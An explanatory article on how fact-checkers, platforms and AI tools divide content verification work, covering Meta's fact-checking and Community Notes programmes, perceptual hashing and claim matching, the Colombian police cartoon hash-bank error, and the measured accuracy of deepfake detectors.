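# How AI systems and human reviewers divide the work of large-scale content verification

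## What content verification is and who does the work

Content verification means establishing whether a post, claim, image, audio clip or video is what it purports to be. Journalists have long done this for their own stories. Social media platforms, fact-checking organisations and volunteers now do it for material posted by strangers. Because there is far more of this material than people can read, these groups use AI systems to find, sort and compare it. Verification often informs content moderation, in which a platform decides whether material breaks its rules and what to do about it. Verification and moderation are separate judgements, because platforms' rules allow some false posts and prohibit many true ones.

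The AI team at Full Fact, a small British charity, says in *How AI can help fact checkers* (2025) that the charity's monitoring tools take in about a third of a million sentences on a typical weekday. At five seconds per sentence, one person would need about 460 hours to read them all. More than 40 organisations share those tools, but most fact-checking organisations are small. Of the 141 that answered the survey for the International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026), 61.7% had ten or fewer full-time employees. Ryan's *2026 census* (2026), for the Reporters' Lab at Duke University, counted 437 active fact-checking projects in 116 countries and 70 languages as of June 1, 2026.

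### An old photograph of a flood

Suppose heavy rain falls on a town, and a user posts a photograph of cars floating down a high street with the caption "our town this morning". The photograph is real, but it is nine years old and from another country.

Verification starts when a person or a program notices a post. According to Meta's *How fact-checking works*, software on Facebook, Instagram and Threads outside the United States looks for signals such as users reporting a post as false or writing comments that express disbelief. Meta may show a suspected post lower in people's feeds before anyone has reviewed it, so an automated guess can reduce the number of people who see it. Fact-checkers also look for claims themselves. Full Fact's tools scan newspapers, broadcasts, online videos, social media and the parliamentary record, and score each claim for "checkworthiness", meaning how likely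 it is to deserve a fact-checker's time.

Fact-checkers choose what to check, and most of what turns up is never checked. PolitiFact, a US fact-checking site that belonged to Meta's programme, explains that Meta's partners apply their own editorial standards. Meta sets limits, however. It wants partners to prioritise viral falsehoods and provably false claims that are timely and consequential, and to leave alone opinion, trivial inaccuracies and the speech of politicians. The flood photograph easily qualifies because it is spreading, can be disproved and may lead people to change their plans. If the mayor had posted it, the rule on politicians might well have excluded it.

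The next step is to check whether a fact-checker has already examined the photograph, since old disaster photographs often recirculate. Software can find copies of the image with a perceptual hash, a short code that changes little when someone resizes or recompresses the file. It can also do claim matching, which finds new statements that repeat a claim already checked, even in other words or another language. A match might settle the case in a minute, but it might also mislead, since the earlier check may have dealt with a different caption. Meta extends a fact-checker's notice to identical and nearly identical posts but generally not to posts that merely make a similar claim, on the grounds that a small change of wording can make a false statement true.

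The next step is manipulation analysis, which examines the file itself for signs that someone edited it, generated it or took it from another context. Some files also carry provenance data, signed information that records how a camera or program made and changed them. In this case, a detector of edits or AI generation would correctly find nothing, because nobody has altered the picture. The useful clue is an older copy of the same picture, which a reverse image search may find.

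An older copy of the photograph proves that it was not taken this morning. Finding out whether the town has flooded takes more research, such as ringing the council, looking at river levels and finding the photographer. Full Fact's checkers trace claims to their source and, where appropriate, give whoever made them a right of reply. In February 2025 its AI team wrote that they never asked a language model whether a claim was true, because no model could answer that reliably. Models have improved a good deal since, but this was how one experienced organisation divided the work between software and staff.

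The checker then chooses one of Meta's six ratings: False, Altered, Partly false, Missing context, Satire or True. Meta's *Content ratings fact-checkers use* reserves Altered for media that someone has edited or synthesised in a misleading way. Authentic media offered as proof of an unrelated event is rated False.

The next step is publication. The fact-checker writes an article and colleagues edit it, while Meta attaches a notice to the post, warns people who have shared it or are about to, and looks for near-identical copies that should carry the same notice. The last step is correction. Fact-checkers ask the people who spread an error to fix it. Full Fact describes a case in which a study of prostate cancer screening was misreported. Its checker contacted the study's author, who corrected the report and then contacted a newspaper, which corrected its coverage. If the fact-checker made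 the mistake, the article needs correcting, and so does the notice on every copy the software found.

### Four questions that people confuse

By the end of this, people have answered four different questions about the post:

- Is the file authentic? Yes. It is an unedited photograph of a real flood.
- Is the claim true? No. The caption gives the wrong place and the wrong year.
- Does the post break a rule? On Meta's platforms, probably not.
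- What should the platform do about it? Perhaps label it and show it to fewer people.

Meta removes misinformation when it is likely to contribute directly to a risk of imminent physical harm or to interference with political processes. The company argues that a general ban on "misinformation" would be unenforceable. A post could be removed, for example, if its caption told residents to escape over a bridge that the river had already carried away. Meta's *Taking action* lists three remedies, which are removing content, reducing its distribution and informing users. A false post that breaks no rule stays up, but Meta can still reduce its distribution and inform users about it. Meta's *Penalties for sharing fact-checked content* separates these measures from the strikes that users receive for breaking rules, though an account that repeatedly posts material rated False or Altered has all its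 posts moved down the feed for 90 days.

A clearly labelled AI-generated picture of a flood can illustrate an accurate report. A photograph of someone's medical file may be authentic and true and still violate that person's privacy. An AI system that answers one of the questions well therefore provides little information about the rest. A detector that correctly reports "no sign of editing" on the flood photograph could even make a hurried reader more confident in a false caption.

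The argument over whether fact-checkers are censors involves the same confusion. Neil Brown, president of the Poynter Institute, which owns PolitiFact, said in January 2025 that fact-checkers had never censored anything and that "Meta always held the cards", according to PolitiFact. He is right that Meta held the power, since it decided what happened to the posts that fact-checkers rated. But a fact-checker choosing between False and Missing context knows roughly how each rating will affect a post, because Meta cuts the reach of False posts "dramatically" and mostly just adds information to those rated Missing context.

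### Who may decide what

"Human reviewer" can mean any of four sorts of people, and their powers differ a great deal.

Platform moderators work for the platform or its contractors. They decide whether a post breaks the platform's rules, and they can take it down. They may therefore never need to find out whether a post about a flooded high street is true. Meta began replacing these moderators with AI systems in 2026.

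Professional fact-checkers decide whether a claim is true and publish their reasons. On their own websites they can check anyone, including politicians. In Meta's programme they can rate posts, and Meta does not change the ratings, but they cannot remove or demote anything themselves. *The future of fact-checking in the algorithmic society* (Stremlau, Mota and Gonzalez, 2026) summarises research that found a similar imbalance in the European Union's disinformation code, under which the platforms hold the data and carry out the measures, while fact-checkers have a marginal role.

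Newsrooms decide what they publish. An editor who doubts the flood photograph can choose not to run it, but she has no say over anyone else's post. Newsrooms and fact-checkers overlap. For-profit media outlets made up 34.8% of the respondents to the International Fact-Checking Network's survey, and the news agency AFP has run fact-checking teams for Meta alongside its ordinary reporting.

Volunteer note contributors write short notes that add context to posts, and rate notes written by others. Under Community Notes, which began on X and has been copied by Meta, an algorithm publishes a note only when enough raters who usually disagree find it helpful. Meta reports more than 1.4 million contributors and more than 50,000 notes after a year and a half in the United States. Mündges (2026), in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, calculates that this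 is 0.036 published notes per contributor. The number of contributors is therefore a poor measure of how much verification takes place.

### How the present arrangement arose

Fact-checkers were working before platforms began funding them, but platform money made the field much bigger. Meta set up its third-party programme after Russia used Facebook and other platforms to influence voters in the 2016 US election (Michigan Public, 2025), and by January 2025 it was funding more than 90 fact-checking organisations. Ryan counted about 180 projects at the end of 2016 and a peak of 464 in 2024.

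By 2017 large platforms were also using machine-learning classifiers to find some kinds of rule-breaking material, including terrorist propaganda. The larger shift came in 2020, when many platforms rapidly adopted automated processes in the first weeks of the pandemic. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued at the time that this should be temporary. The change lasted, as the group acknowledged in the title of a later piece, *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (York and McSherry, 2026).

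On January 7, 2025, Meta announced that it would end third-party fact-checking in the United States and replace it with Community Notes. Within months it had stopped putting new fact-check labels on posts there, according to a company statement that Social Media Today reprinted. Ten American partners lost their contracts. The programme continued in other countries. *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, cites press reports that Meta renewed its contracts for 2026 at reduced funding. In September 2026 Meta began testing notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries of Latin America. La Nación's *Meta comienza a probar el reemplazo de la verificación de datos* reports that Meta intends to phase out fact-checking in each country once it is confident that the notes work. Fourteen organisations in the region take part in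 the fact-checking programme, and LatamChequea (2026), a network of 47 fact-checkers, has asked Meta to keep them on and treat notes as an addition.

The American evidence makes it doubtful that notes do the same job as the old programme. Indicator, an online publication, found notes on 3.0% of the Instagram posts that AFP's US bureau had fact-checked since April 2025; the equivalent rate on X was 20.5%. Meta replies that it now labels twice as many posts a day as the old programme did. Both can be true, since contributors may be writing about other things. But the posts without notes included false claims about children's vaccines and voter fraud, which are close to the old programme's main purpose.

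Platform funding for fact-checkers fell quickly. The International Fact-Checking Network found that Meta's programme supplied an average of 45.5% of a fact-checking organisation's revenue in 2024 and 34.3% in 2025, while TikTok's share fell from 11.9% to 5.1%. The closure of USAID, the American foreign aid agency, also cut media funding across Eastern Europe, Asia, Africa and Latin America. In the network's survey, 45.3% of organisations reported falling revenue and 38.3% had cut staff. Ryan counted more than 30 projects that stopped publishing in 2025 and only ten that started. Those that stopped included the Irish outlet Logically Facts, which had lost its income from both platforms.

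Jacobson (2026), in *At GlobalFact 2026, fact-checkers report challenges, resilience*, takes some comfort in the total being still only 27 below its peak. This is weak comfort, because a project that has lost half its staff still counts as one project.

### Counting errors

A system that flags false posts can go wrong in two ways. A false positive is sound material that it wrongly flags, and a false negative is bad material that it misses. Suppose a classifier reads 10,000 posts about the flood, of which 100 are false. That share, 1%, is the base rate. The numbers here are invented:

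| | False posts | Sound posts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 198 (false positives) | 278 |
| Not flagged | 20 (false negatives) | 9,702 | 9,722 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of bad items that the system flagged, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are bad, here 80 out of 278, or about 29%. The classifier wrongly flags only 2% of sound posts, but sound posts so outnumber bad ones that roughly seven in ten flags are wrong.

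If the same classifier runs on a batch where 1,000 of the 10,000 posts are false, it will flag 800 of them along with 180 sound ones, and precision will rise to 82%. A precision figure from a test set that is half fakes is therefore a poor guide to performance on a live feed, where fakes may be rare. Recall is hard to measure because someone has to check the 9,722 unflagged posts in the first batch, or a decent sample of them, to discover that 20 were false.

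How much the errors matter depends on what happens to a flagged post. A fact-checker who reviews the flagged posts wastes an afternoon on the 198 false positives, but if the platform removes flagged posts automatically, 198 people lose posts that had nothing wrong with them.

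## Finding copies and repeats of material already checked

Before a fact-checker rings the council about the flood photograph, it is worth finding out whether a colleague has already checked it. Software can do most of this search, using perceptual hashes for pictures and claim matching for statements. A person has already judged the original, so the software only has to recognise the repeat. This is much easier than deciding whether something is true, though a matching mistake can spread widely.

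### How software recognises a picture

Any computer can tell whether two files are identical, but copies on social media rarely are. Apps resize and recompress pictures, and users crop them or take screenshots. A perceptual hash has to stay nearly the same through all of this. Meta, then still called Facebook, released its own hash, PDQ, for anyone to use. In Facebook's *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer* (2019), the company credits an older hash, pHash, as the inspiration and introduces a companion tool for video. PDQ works in four steps:

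1. **Normalise the image.** The software resizes the picture, turns it grey, then smooths and shrinks it to a grid of 64 by 64 brightness values. Colour and fine detail disappear, along with most traces of compression.
2. **Compute the code.** A calculation called a discrete cosine transform redescribes the grid as a sum of wave patterns, from broad areas of light and dark down to fine texture. PDQ keeps a 16-by-16 block of the broad patterns, which gives 256 numbers. It writes 1 for each number above the median and 0 for each of the others, and the result is a code of 256 bits.
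3. **Count the differing bits.** The software lines up two codes and counts the positions where they disagree. This count is the Hamming distance. The short codes 10110010 and 10010011, for instance, have a Hamming distance of 2.
4. **Compare the count with a threshold.** If the distance is at or below the threshold, the software treats the pictures as copies. The notes to a version of PDQ on pkg.go.dev, a directory of code packages, give the recommended threshold as 31 bits.

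*Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques* (2022) explains that the codes of two unrelated pictures should agree on each bit about half the time. The codes should therefore differ in about half their positions, which for PDQ is 128 bits. If the bits were independent, the standard deviation would be 8 bits, so a distance of 31 would be 12 standard deviations below the average and accidental matches would practically never happen.

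Real pictures are more likely to match by accident because many share a similar layout, such as a bright sky above dark ground. A platform also compares each upload with every entry in its store, which creates many opportunities for a false match. Very plain images are a particular problem because they contain too little detail for the hash to describe. PDQ therefore gives each image a quality score, and the same notes recommend discarding any hash that scores 49 or less.

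A looser threshold catches copies that people have altered more heavily, and it also catches some pictures that aren't copies at all. The distances in this table are invented:

| Upload | Bits that differ from the checked flood photograph | Match at 31? | Match at 83? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same photograph, recompressed | 6 | Yes | Yes |
| The same photograph with a large banner across it | 44 | No (missed copy) | Yes |
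| A different flooded street | 79 | No | Yes (false match) |
| A dog on a sofa | 126 | No | No |

The threshold of 83 comes from an experiment in *Re-purposing Perceptual Hashing based Client Side Scanning for Physical Surveillance* (2022), a study of software that scans people's devices for illegal images. The researchers set PDQ's threshold at 0.325 of the code's length, or about 83 bits, and 1% of harmless images produced a match. They chose a threshold with a false positive rate slightly above zero to show the trade-off, so the 1% figure doesn't measure how PDQ performs on any platform.

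A 1% false positive rate would still be far too high for most purposes. Suppose users upload a million pictures a day and 1,000 of them are copies of something in the store. Even if the software found every copy, it would also flag about 10,000 pictures that aren't copies, so precision would be about 9%. That might be tolerable if reviewers check the flagged pictures, but hardly if the software deletes them automatically.

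### How software recognises a claim

Statements are harder to match than pictures, since people can repeat a claim without reusing any of its words. According to Full Fact's published description of its matching tool, the software first splits articles, posts and transcripts into sentences and looks for claims, which Full Fact defines as the checkable part of a sentence. A classifier sorts the claims into types, such as those about quantities or about cause and effect, and drops predictions, which nobody can verify yet. This filtering cuts the day's material from hundreds of thousands of sentences to tens of thousands.

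A language model then turns each remaining sentence, and every claim Full Fact has recently checked, into a vector, a long list of numbers that can be pictured as an arrow. Sentences with similar meanings should have arrows that point in nearly the same direction, so the software scores each sentence against each claim by the cosine of the angle between their arrows. The cosine is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The checked claims with the highest scores are the candidates for a match.

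Full Fact found that vectors alone often confused different people or places. Its developers added components to identify named entities and label parts of speech, then trained a neural network to use this information and the vectors to estimate how likely two sentences were to match. They describe the result as far more accurate. More recently they have added a generative AI model, mainly because it needs far fewer examples to learn from. Full Fact is comfortable using such a model to judge whether two claims mean essentially the same thing, since the answer is in their text.

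Here is an invented pair that differs only in a date:

- Checked last year and found false: "The council spent £2 million on flood defences in 2023."
- Broadcast this morning: "The council spent £2 million on flood defences in 2024."

Both sentences contain a claim about a quantity, so both pass the classifier. Their vectors are almost parallel because the sentences differ by only one word, and the old fact-check comes up as the best candidate. A system that stopped there would report a repeat. Comparing the entities shows the same council and sum but a different year, so the final model should classify the claims as different. The new claim may well be true. If the software wrongly matches them and nobody notices, a fact-checker could demand a correction from someone who had the figures right.

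Requiring all dates and numbers to be identical wouldn't solve the problem, because "nearly two million" and "£1.98 million" may express the same claim. "The council spent £2 million last year" means one thing in 2024 and another in 2025, so the software also needs the date of the statement. In politics, a figure is often correct when a minister first uses it and wrong a year later. Full Fact lists contacting an MP who keeps repeating out-of-date information as one use of its tool.

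At Full Fact, a claim match alerts a person, who decides what to do about it. Meta's matching of near-identical pictures is safer to automate, because when two photographs differ by only a few bits, it is usually because someone has saved the file again.

Matching across languages can also go wrong because names change spelling between alphabets, "1,500" means 1.5 in German, and a Spanish *billón* is a thousand times an English billion. Full Fact's tools work in three languages across 30 countries, and the charity says the generative model has made it much easier to add others. It also says its earlier system could "consistently find repeats of a claim", but it gives no precision or recall for either version in any language.

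Fact-checkers in 25 Arabic-speaking organisations have published over 200 articles about claims that the tools found, which is the closest thing to a result. This is good evidence that the monitoring is useful, but little evidence of how well the matching works. Judging the matcher would require its error rates for each pair of languages, preferably on a test set with many examples like the one about flood defences.

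### One fact-check, many labels

Matching suits machines because a person makes the difficult judgement once and the system can then repeat it with almost no extra work. According to Meta's *Report March 2025* (2025) to the European Union, the company used over 150,000 fact-checking articles to label over 27 million pieces of content on Facebook in the EU between July and December 2024, or about 180 pieces per article. On Instagram, 43,000 articles produced labels on over a million pieces, or about 23 per article.

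Meta's total of 27 million covers all the distinct pieces of content that carried a warning, including re-shares. It includes both posts that fact-checkers rated themselves and copies that software found, and Meta doesn't report the two separately. Software must have found a large number of them, because Meta had only about 29 fact-checking partners in the EU and they could not have rated 27 million posts by hand.

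The number of articles also looks odd, but it includes every article Meta used during the six months, whenever it was written. Many were probably older fact-checks that still applied to new copies, which is how matching should work. If those partners had written all 150,000 within the six months, each would have published about 28 a day, weekends included.

Meta also reports that people abandoned 47% of attempts to re-share labelled content on Facebook after the warning. The warning's own effect is probably smaller, because some of those people would have changed their minds anyway, and Meta gives no comparison with similar unlabelled posts.

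The totals have been falling. The European Digital Media Observatory's *Top ten disinformation stories in the EU* quotes an earlier Meta figure of over 68 million labelled pieces on Facebook and Instagram together for the second half of 2023. Meta's *Report March 2026* (2026) gives a figure of over 17 million on Facebook for the second half of 2025, from over 120,000 articles. The latest count includes only content that users created in the European Economic Area, while the 2024 count included anything that people in the EU viewed, so part of the drop may come from the change in method.

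### The Colombian police cartoon

A system that repeats a person's good judgements will also repeat the bad ones. The best-documented example concerns content moderation rather than fact-checking, but the matching works in much the same way. Meta keeps Media Matching Service banks, which are stores of hashes, each tied to a particular rule. When an upload matches an entry, the bank can delete it, cover it with a warning screen or leave it alone, depending on how Meta has set that bank up. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2022), an advocacy group, noted in its comment on the case that such a bank seems to hold only material that Meta has already identified and cannot spot new examples.

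The Oversight Board's ruling *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) describes a cartoon that a Facebook user in Colombia posted in a comment in September 2020, during protests over a police killing. The cartoon imitated the crest of the National Police and showed three officers beating a figure on the ground, with the words "Bolillo y Pata", which Meta translated as "Baton and Kick". It did not break any of Meta's rules.

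At some point a reviewer mistakenly added the cartoon to an image bank meant for criminal organisations. To prevent such mistakes, Meta required two reviewers to agree before an image could enter that bank. In January 2022, 16 months after the user had posted the cartoon in a comment, the system found it and took it down. Only three people had viewed the comment by then, and nobody had reported it.

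The user appealed. A second review upheld the removal but gave a different reason, which was also wrong, that the cartoon broke the rule on violence and incitement. In total, 215 people appealed against removals of the same cartoon, and reviewers found in favour of 210 of them (98%). This user was apparently one of the five who lost.

None of those 210 decisions removed the cartoon from the bank. Each restored one post, and the system kept deleting others. Meta's monitoring detected the successful appeals and sent an alert to an engineering team around the time of the removal, but nobody had acted on the alert when the Board raised the case a month later. Meta then restored the comment, reversed the remaining removals and cancelled the penalties that had come with them. It barred the Board from publishing the total number of removals, saying the number wouldn't accurately reflect the quality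 of its matching systems.

The hashing worked correctly. The software found the same cartoon every time and would have scored perfectly on a test of how well it recognised copies. But every removal was a false positive, because the cartoon should not have been in the bank. A bank can therefore have excellent matching and poor precision, and its owner will only find out by checking its contents.

### When the same file means something else

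Even a correct entry can produce wrong results, because a perceptual hash describes only the image, and the judgement often depends on the words around it. Suppose a fact-checker rates the flood photograph False because the caption gives the wrong town and year. Another user then posts the same photograph to warn her neighbours that it is an old picture from abroad, and a newspaper prints it above an article about the hoax. Software that compared only the pictures would treat both debunks as copies of the false post.

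A doctored picture may deserve Meta's Satire rating on a comedy page but its Altered rating on a page that presents it as news. A hash also can't help choose between these ratings, since it is the same for both posts. Meta attaches no warning label to satire but sharply reduces the reach of posts rated Altered.

Some moderation rules explicitly depend on context. At the time of the cartoon case, Meta's policy on dangerous organisations banned "praise, substantive support and representation" of them. A supporter might post a photograph of an armed group's leader as praise, while a victim might post the same photograph as condemnation. Images of child sexual abuse hardly raise this difficulty, because no caption could make them acceptable. Automatic removal is therefore much easier to defend for some banks than for others. Where the caption matters, a match is better used as a hint, and the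 Oversight Board records that Meta's banks can already give guidance to a moderator reviewing a post.

Entries can also go out of date. In July 2024 Meta stopped removing content solely for breaking its policy on manipulated video, so any entry that was in a bank only because of that policy would no longer have been correct.

### Getting bad entries out

The Board asked for stronger procedures for checking entries before they are added. But the cartoon was added despite a rule that required two people to agree, and two people may misunderstand a Colombian joke in the same way. It makes sense to spend the extra effort on the entries that could do the most damage.

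One way to find bank entries that need another look is by reach. Meta has an alert for banks that contain material it considers viral, so that reviewers can recheck entries that affect a great many posts. Reach has to be counted across all copies of an image. The comment in the Colombian case had three views, so ranking posts individually would have put it at the bottom.

Successful appeals are the other signal. The Board recommended that Meta reassess entries whose removals users often appeal and often get overturned, and that it set a time limit for taking the bad ones out. In Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, last updated in June 2023, the company agreed to do this gradually and described several tools:

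- An "appeals circuit breaker" pauses an entry after a small number of successful appeals, provided that they make up a reasonable share of all the appeals, until someone has reviewed it again.
- "Ignore" banks hold images that reviewers have cleared, so that the system stops removing them.
- In some established banks, staff pull out entries with a high rate of appeal within 48 hours so that reviewers can reconsider them.
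- A newer tool tries to work out whether errors come from the matching algorithm or from a person who banked the wrong image.

The circuit breaker is probably the most useful of these, because it stops the damage before anyone investigates. In the Colombian case, it could have acted after the first few successful appeals instead of waiting for the Board. But not all of Meta's banks had one in 2023. Separate teams run the banks, and the company said no single team could impose a common solution.

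Appeals are also a weak signal of mistakes, because few people make them. In the second half of 2025 Meta removed over 3.4 million pieces of content from Facebook in the European Economic Area under its rules on harmful health misinformation, inauthentic behaviour and interference with voting. Users appealed against just over 3,000 of those removals, roughly one in a thousand, and got 2,081 pieces restored. People who run fake accounts have little reason to appeal, so the rate among ordinary users may be higher. At one in a thousand, a bank entry would have to remove about 5,000 legitimate posts to attract five appeals. A platform therefore also needs to check random samples of what its banks remove, whether or not anyone has appealed.

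The Board's last recommendation was that Meta publish error rates for wrongly banked content, broken down by policy. Meta declined, arguing that figures for individual banks would confuse people because matching is only one part of a larger system and a later step may correct an earlier error. This argument has some merit, but it fits the cartoon case poorly, because the later step there was an appeal and the reviewer upheld the removal for a different wrong reason.

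## Detecting manipulated and AI-generated media

If no earlier check of a picture, clip or recording can be found, verifying it means examining the file itself. Some methods are used to look for signs that AI generated the file or someone edited it. Others are used to work out where and when the scene was recorded. Software can run a few of these methods on every upload, but the rest need an investigator.

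### What each method can establish

A trained detector is a program that has learned from a large collection of files labelled real or fake. It gives each new file a score, often between 0 and 1, and whoever runs it picks the threshold above which a file counts as fake. Many detectors rely on fine traces that generators leave in pixels or sound. People now also ask general-purpose AI models such as Gemini whether a picture is real. Either way, a high score means the file resembles known fakes. A new generator or an unusual photograph can easily mislead the detector.

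A watermark is a signal that an AI tool adds to its own output. Google's SynthID makes small changes to pixels or sound that people don't notice but that matching software can find. Finding the watermark is strong evidence that a tool using SynthID made or altered the file, but not finding it means little, because many tools add no watermark and heavy editing can damage one. A watermark alone also doesn't show whether AI sharpened a real scene or invented one. *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a picture of a hospital arrival in which fact-checkers reported a watermark, while the post itself disclosed that AI had enhanced the image.

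Provenance data depends on honest makers documenting their work. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which calls its records Content Credentials. When a camera or program saves a file, it records what it did, computes a cryptographic hash of the contents and signs the record with a digital key. Software can later check the signature and recompute the hash to see whether it still matches. Unlike a perceptual hash, a cryptographic hash changes completely if one pixel changes, so any unrecorded edit produces a mismatch. A valid record establishes who signed the file and that nobody has altered it since, but the caption may still be false, and someone can use a signing camera to photograph a fake image on a screen.

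Most files have no provenance record. The Oversight Board's *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* notes that some AI tools attach no metadata and that users can easily remove it. It also cites a study in which only some of the images and videos from Meta's own AI tools carried Content Credentials, although Meta sits on the C2PA's steering committee.

Reverse image search can show that the flood photograph is older than claimed by finding an earlier copy. Finding no earlier copy proves very little, since the original may never have been online. The search is automatic, but a person has to judge whether the older page gives a reliable date.

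Geolocation means using visible details to work out where an image was taken. An investigator might compare the shop signs, rooflines and road markings in the flood photograph with street-level and satellite images. Shadows, weather records and a shop that closed in a known year can help to date the photograph. AI models can suggest places to look, but a person has to confirm the match.

| Method | What a positive result shows | What a negative result shows | Runs unattended? |
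|---|---|---|---|
| Trained detector | The file resembles known fakes | The file doesn't resemble them | Yes |
| Watermark check | A particular kind of tool made or altered the file | Very little | Yes |
| Provenance check | Who signed the file, and that it is unchanged since | Very little, if the record is missing | Yes |
| Reverse image search | The picture is at least as old as the copy | Very little | The search does, the judgement doesn't |
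| Geolocation and dating | Where and roughly when someone recorded the scene | The place or time is wrong, or remains unknown | No |

### Detector scores in the laboratory and in circulation

Detectors usually score well on the collections that researchers build to test them. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on files that people had flagged as suspicious in 2024, many of them through TrueMedia.org, a free detection site used by journalists and fact-checkers. It measured AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen fake scores higher than a randomly chosen real file. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The AUC of GenConViT, a video detector, fell from 0.96 on its developers' test data to 0.63 on the flagged files. An audio detector, AASIST, fell from 1.00 to 0.43, and an image detector, NPR, fell from 0.98 to 0.53.

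Commercial detectors did better. The best ones correctly classified 78% of videos, 82% of images and 89% of audio clips. The audio figure is probably too high, because the labellers used commercial detectors to help classify some difficult recordings. Poor tuning also explains part of the gap between free and commercial tools. In *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025) raised a simple image detector's accuracy by 18 points, to 81%, by adjusting its training settings.

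Those fakes are now two years old, and tests on newer ones are no more encouraging. Yu and colleagues collected 600 AI-generated or edited images that had circulated publicly, mostly alongside news events and false claims, and 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. They counted an image as fake only if they had specific evidence, such as the creator's admission or the original photograph. The ten detectors built purely for images caught an average of 28% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 12% of the genuine photographs.

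One of these, PE-518, had an average balanced accuracy of 95% on eight other benchmarks but scored 61% on the new set. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on fakes and on real pictures, and guessing gives 50%.

General-purpose models did better. Gemini-3.8-Flash caught 60% of the fakes and wrongly flagged only 1.6% of the photographs. Knowledge of events seems to be part of the reason. Kimi-K3 flagged a picture of the Hollywood sign in flames as fake partly because the real sign had survived the fire. Such knowledge would help less with a picture of a small-town high street. The models also relied on captions and visible logos. When the researchers cropped the surrounding material from 126 of the posts, the models' average recall on those posts fell by 13 points. Some models may also have been trained on the same fakes, which would inflate their scores.

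Small edits were the hardest to detect. The set includes 20 edited pictures for which the researchers had the originals, and on 17 of these pairs, most of the 24 systems accepted both versions. One photograph was supposed to show that a fire hazard was gone, but somebody had edited out two parked vehicles. No system both accepted the original and rejected the edit.

Fakes that make the news are presumably harder to spot than the average AI picture, so these results are more representative of the cases fact-checkers handle than of everything on a platform. They are still useful to fact-checkers, who need help with those cases.

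Video detectors have similar trouble. *RobustSora* (2025) tested detectors on clips from recent generators, including Sora 2, and the most accurate one was right 82% of the time. Detectors did 5 to 8 points worse on AI clips after the researchers erased the watermarks, so part of their success came from marks that a forger could remove. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) includes a harder set of 633 AI videos that all five human reviewers had judged real. Detectors did little better than chance at separating these from matching genuine videos.

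Vendors' figures are much higher. According to Tom's Guide's *Researchers tracked 821 deepfake attacks*, the company Resemble AI claims 95.8% accuracy on images and 98.2% on video. Both figures come from its own tests. No outside party has yet validated them, and the record of other detectors is a good reason to wait until one does.

### Other languages and degraded copies

Fake-speech detectors can be less accurate in languages other than English. In Deepfake-Eval-2024, audio detectors retrained on part of the collection were 7 percentage points less accurate on non-English clips. In *HQ-MPSD* (2025), which covers recordings that are only partly fake, the best detector had an error rate of 0.29% in English, but all the detectors did considerably worse in seven languages they had not been trained on.

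The gap in detector performance isn't simply between English and other languages. *BabelFake* (2026) compared detectors on audio-visual fakes in English, German, Italian, French and Spanish and found no language that was consistently hardest. *AT-ADD* (2026) tested speech in 58 languages. On a measure that combines precision and recall, its five best systems averaged 87% in languages with at least 1,000 training clips and 82% in those with fewer than 100. The number of clips in a language was only weakly related to performance, and the generator and recording conditions also mattered.

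Background music was a bigger problem for detectors than language in Deepfake-Eval-2024. It lowered their accuracy by 18 points, mostly because they missed more fakes, and anyone can add music to a clip.

Copying also damages the evidence. *ML-ITW* (2026) finds that speech detectors are considerably less accurate on clips from social media, and attributes this partly to how platforms encode and compress files. In *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection*, Wojciak and anlen (2025) describe a clip of an Israeli strike in Tehran that reached analysts as a recording of security-camera footage playing on a monitor. The copying had removed metadata and blurred the traces that detectors need. Many detectors also look for faces, so they are of little use on footage of explosions, fires or flooded streets.

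### How well people do

Unaided people are not much better than chance at telling real media from AI-generated media. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, asked 165 people to sort difficult real and AI-generated pictures. They were right 54% of the time and spent about seven seconds on each picture. In *Reality Perception Gap* (2026), 212 undergraduates and 13 AI specialists judged video clips. They correctly identified 44.5% of the fake clips and 66.9% of the real ones, for a balanced accuracy of about 56%.

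Forensic analysts almost certainly do better, but the usual figure for their accuracy is an estimate. Chandra and colleagues estimated trained analysts' accuracy at 90% or more because a second labeller disagreed with the first on fewer than 10% of items. However, two people can agree and both be wrong, and the team had excluded items it couldn't decide.

The analysts also ran reverse image searches, looked for the full-length originals and read published fact-checks, whereas the detectors were given only the file. The comparison therefore shows the value of investigation more than experts' ability to spot fakes by eye.

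### A thousand fakes in a million uploads

Suppose users upload 1,000,000 items, of which 1,000 are deceptive fakes, and a platform runs a detector with 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. This detector is much better than any in the recent tests on circulating material. It flags 950 of the fakes and 1% of the other 999,000 items, or 9,990, so its precision is 950 out of 10,940, about 8.7%. If a reviewer spent ten minutes on each flagged item, the review would take about 1,800 hours, mostly on false positives.

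A second test can help a lot if it is independent, meaning its mistakes are unrelated to the first test's. Before any test, the odds that an item is fake are 1 to 999. A fake is 95 times as likely as a sound item to be flagged, so one flag raises the odds 95-fold, to about 1 to 10.5. A second flag from an equally good independent test raises them 95-fold again, to about 9 to 1. Both tests flag about 900 fakes and only about 100 sound items.

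Two detectors with similar training are unlikely to make independent errors. If blurring or a text overlay causes an error in one, it may well cause an error in the other. The table shows what happens if the second detector repeats half of the first one's false alarms. The last two rows use error rates that Yu and colleagues measured.

| Test | Fakes flagged | Sound items flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
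| One detector, 95% recall and 1% false positives | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| Plus an equally good independent test | about 900 | about 100 | 90% |
| Plus a second detector that repeats half the false alarms | about 900 | about 5,000 | 15% |
| One detector with Gemini-3.8-Flash's measured rates | 600 | about 15,700 | 3.7% |
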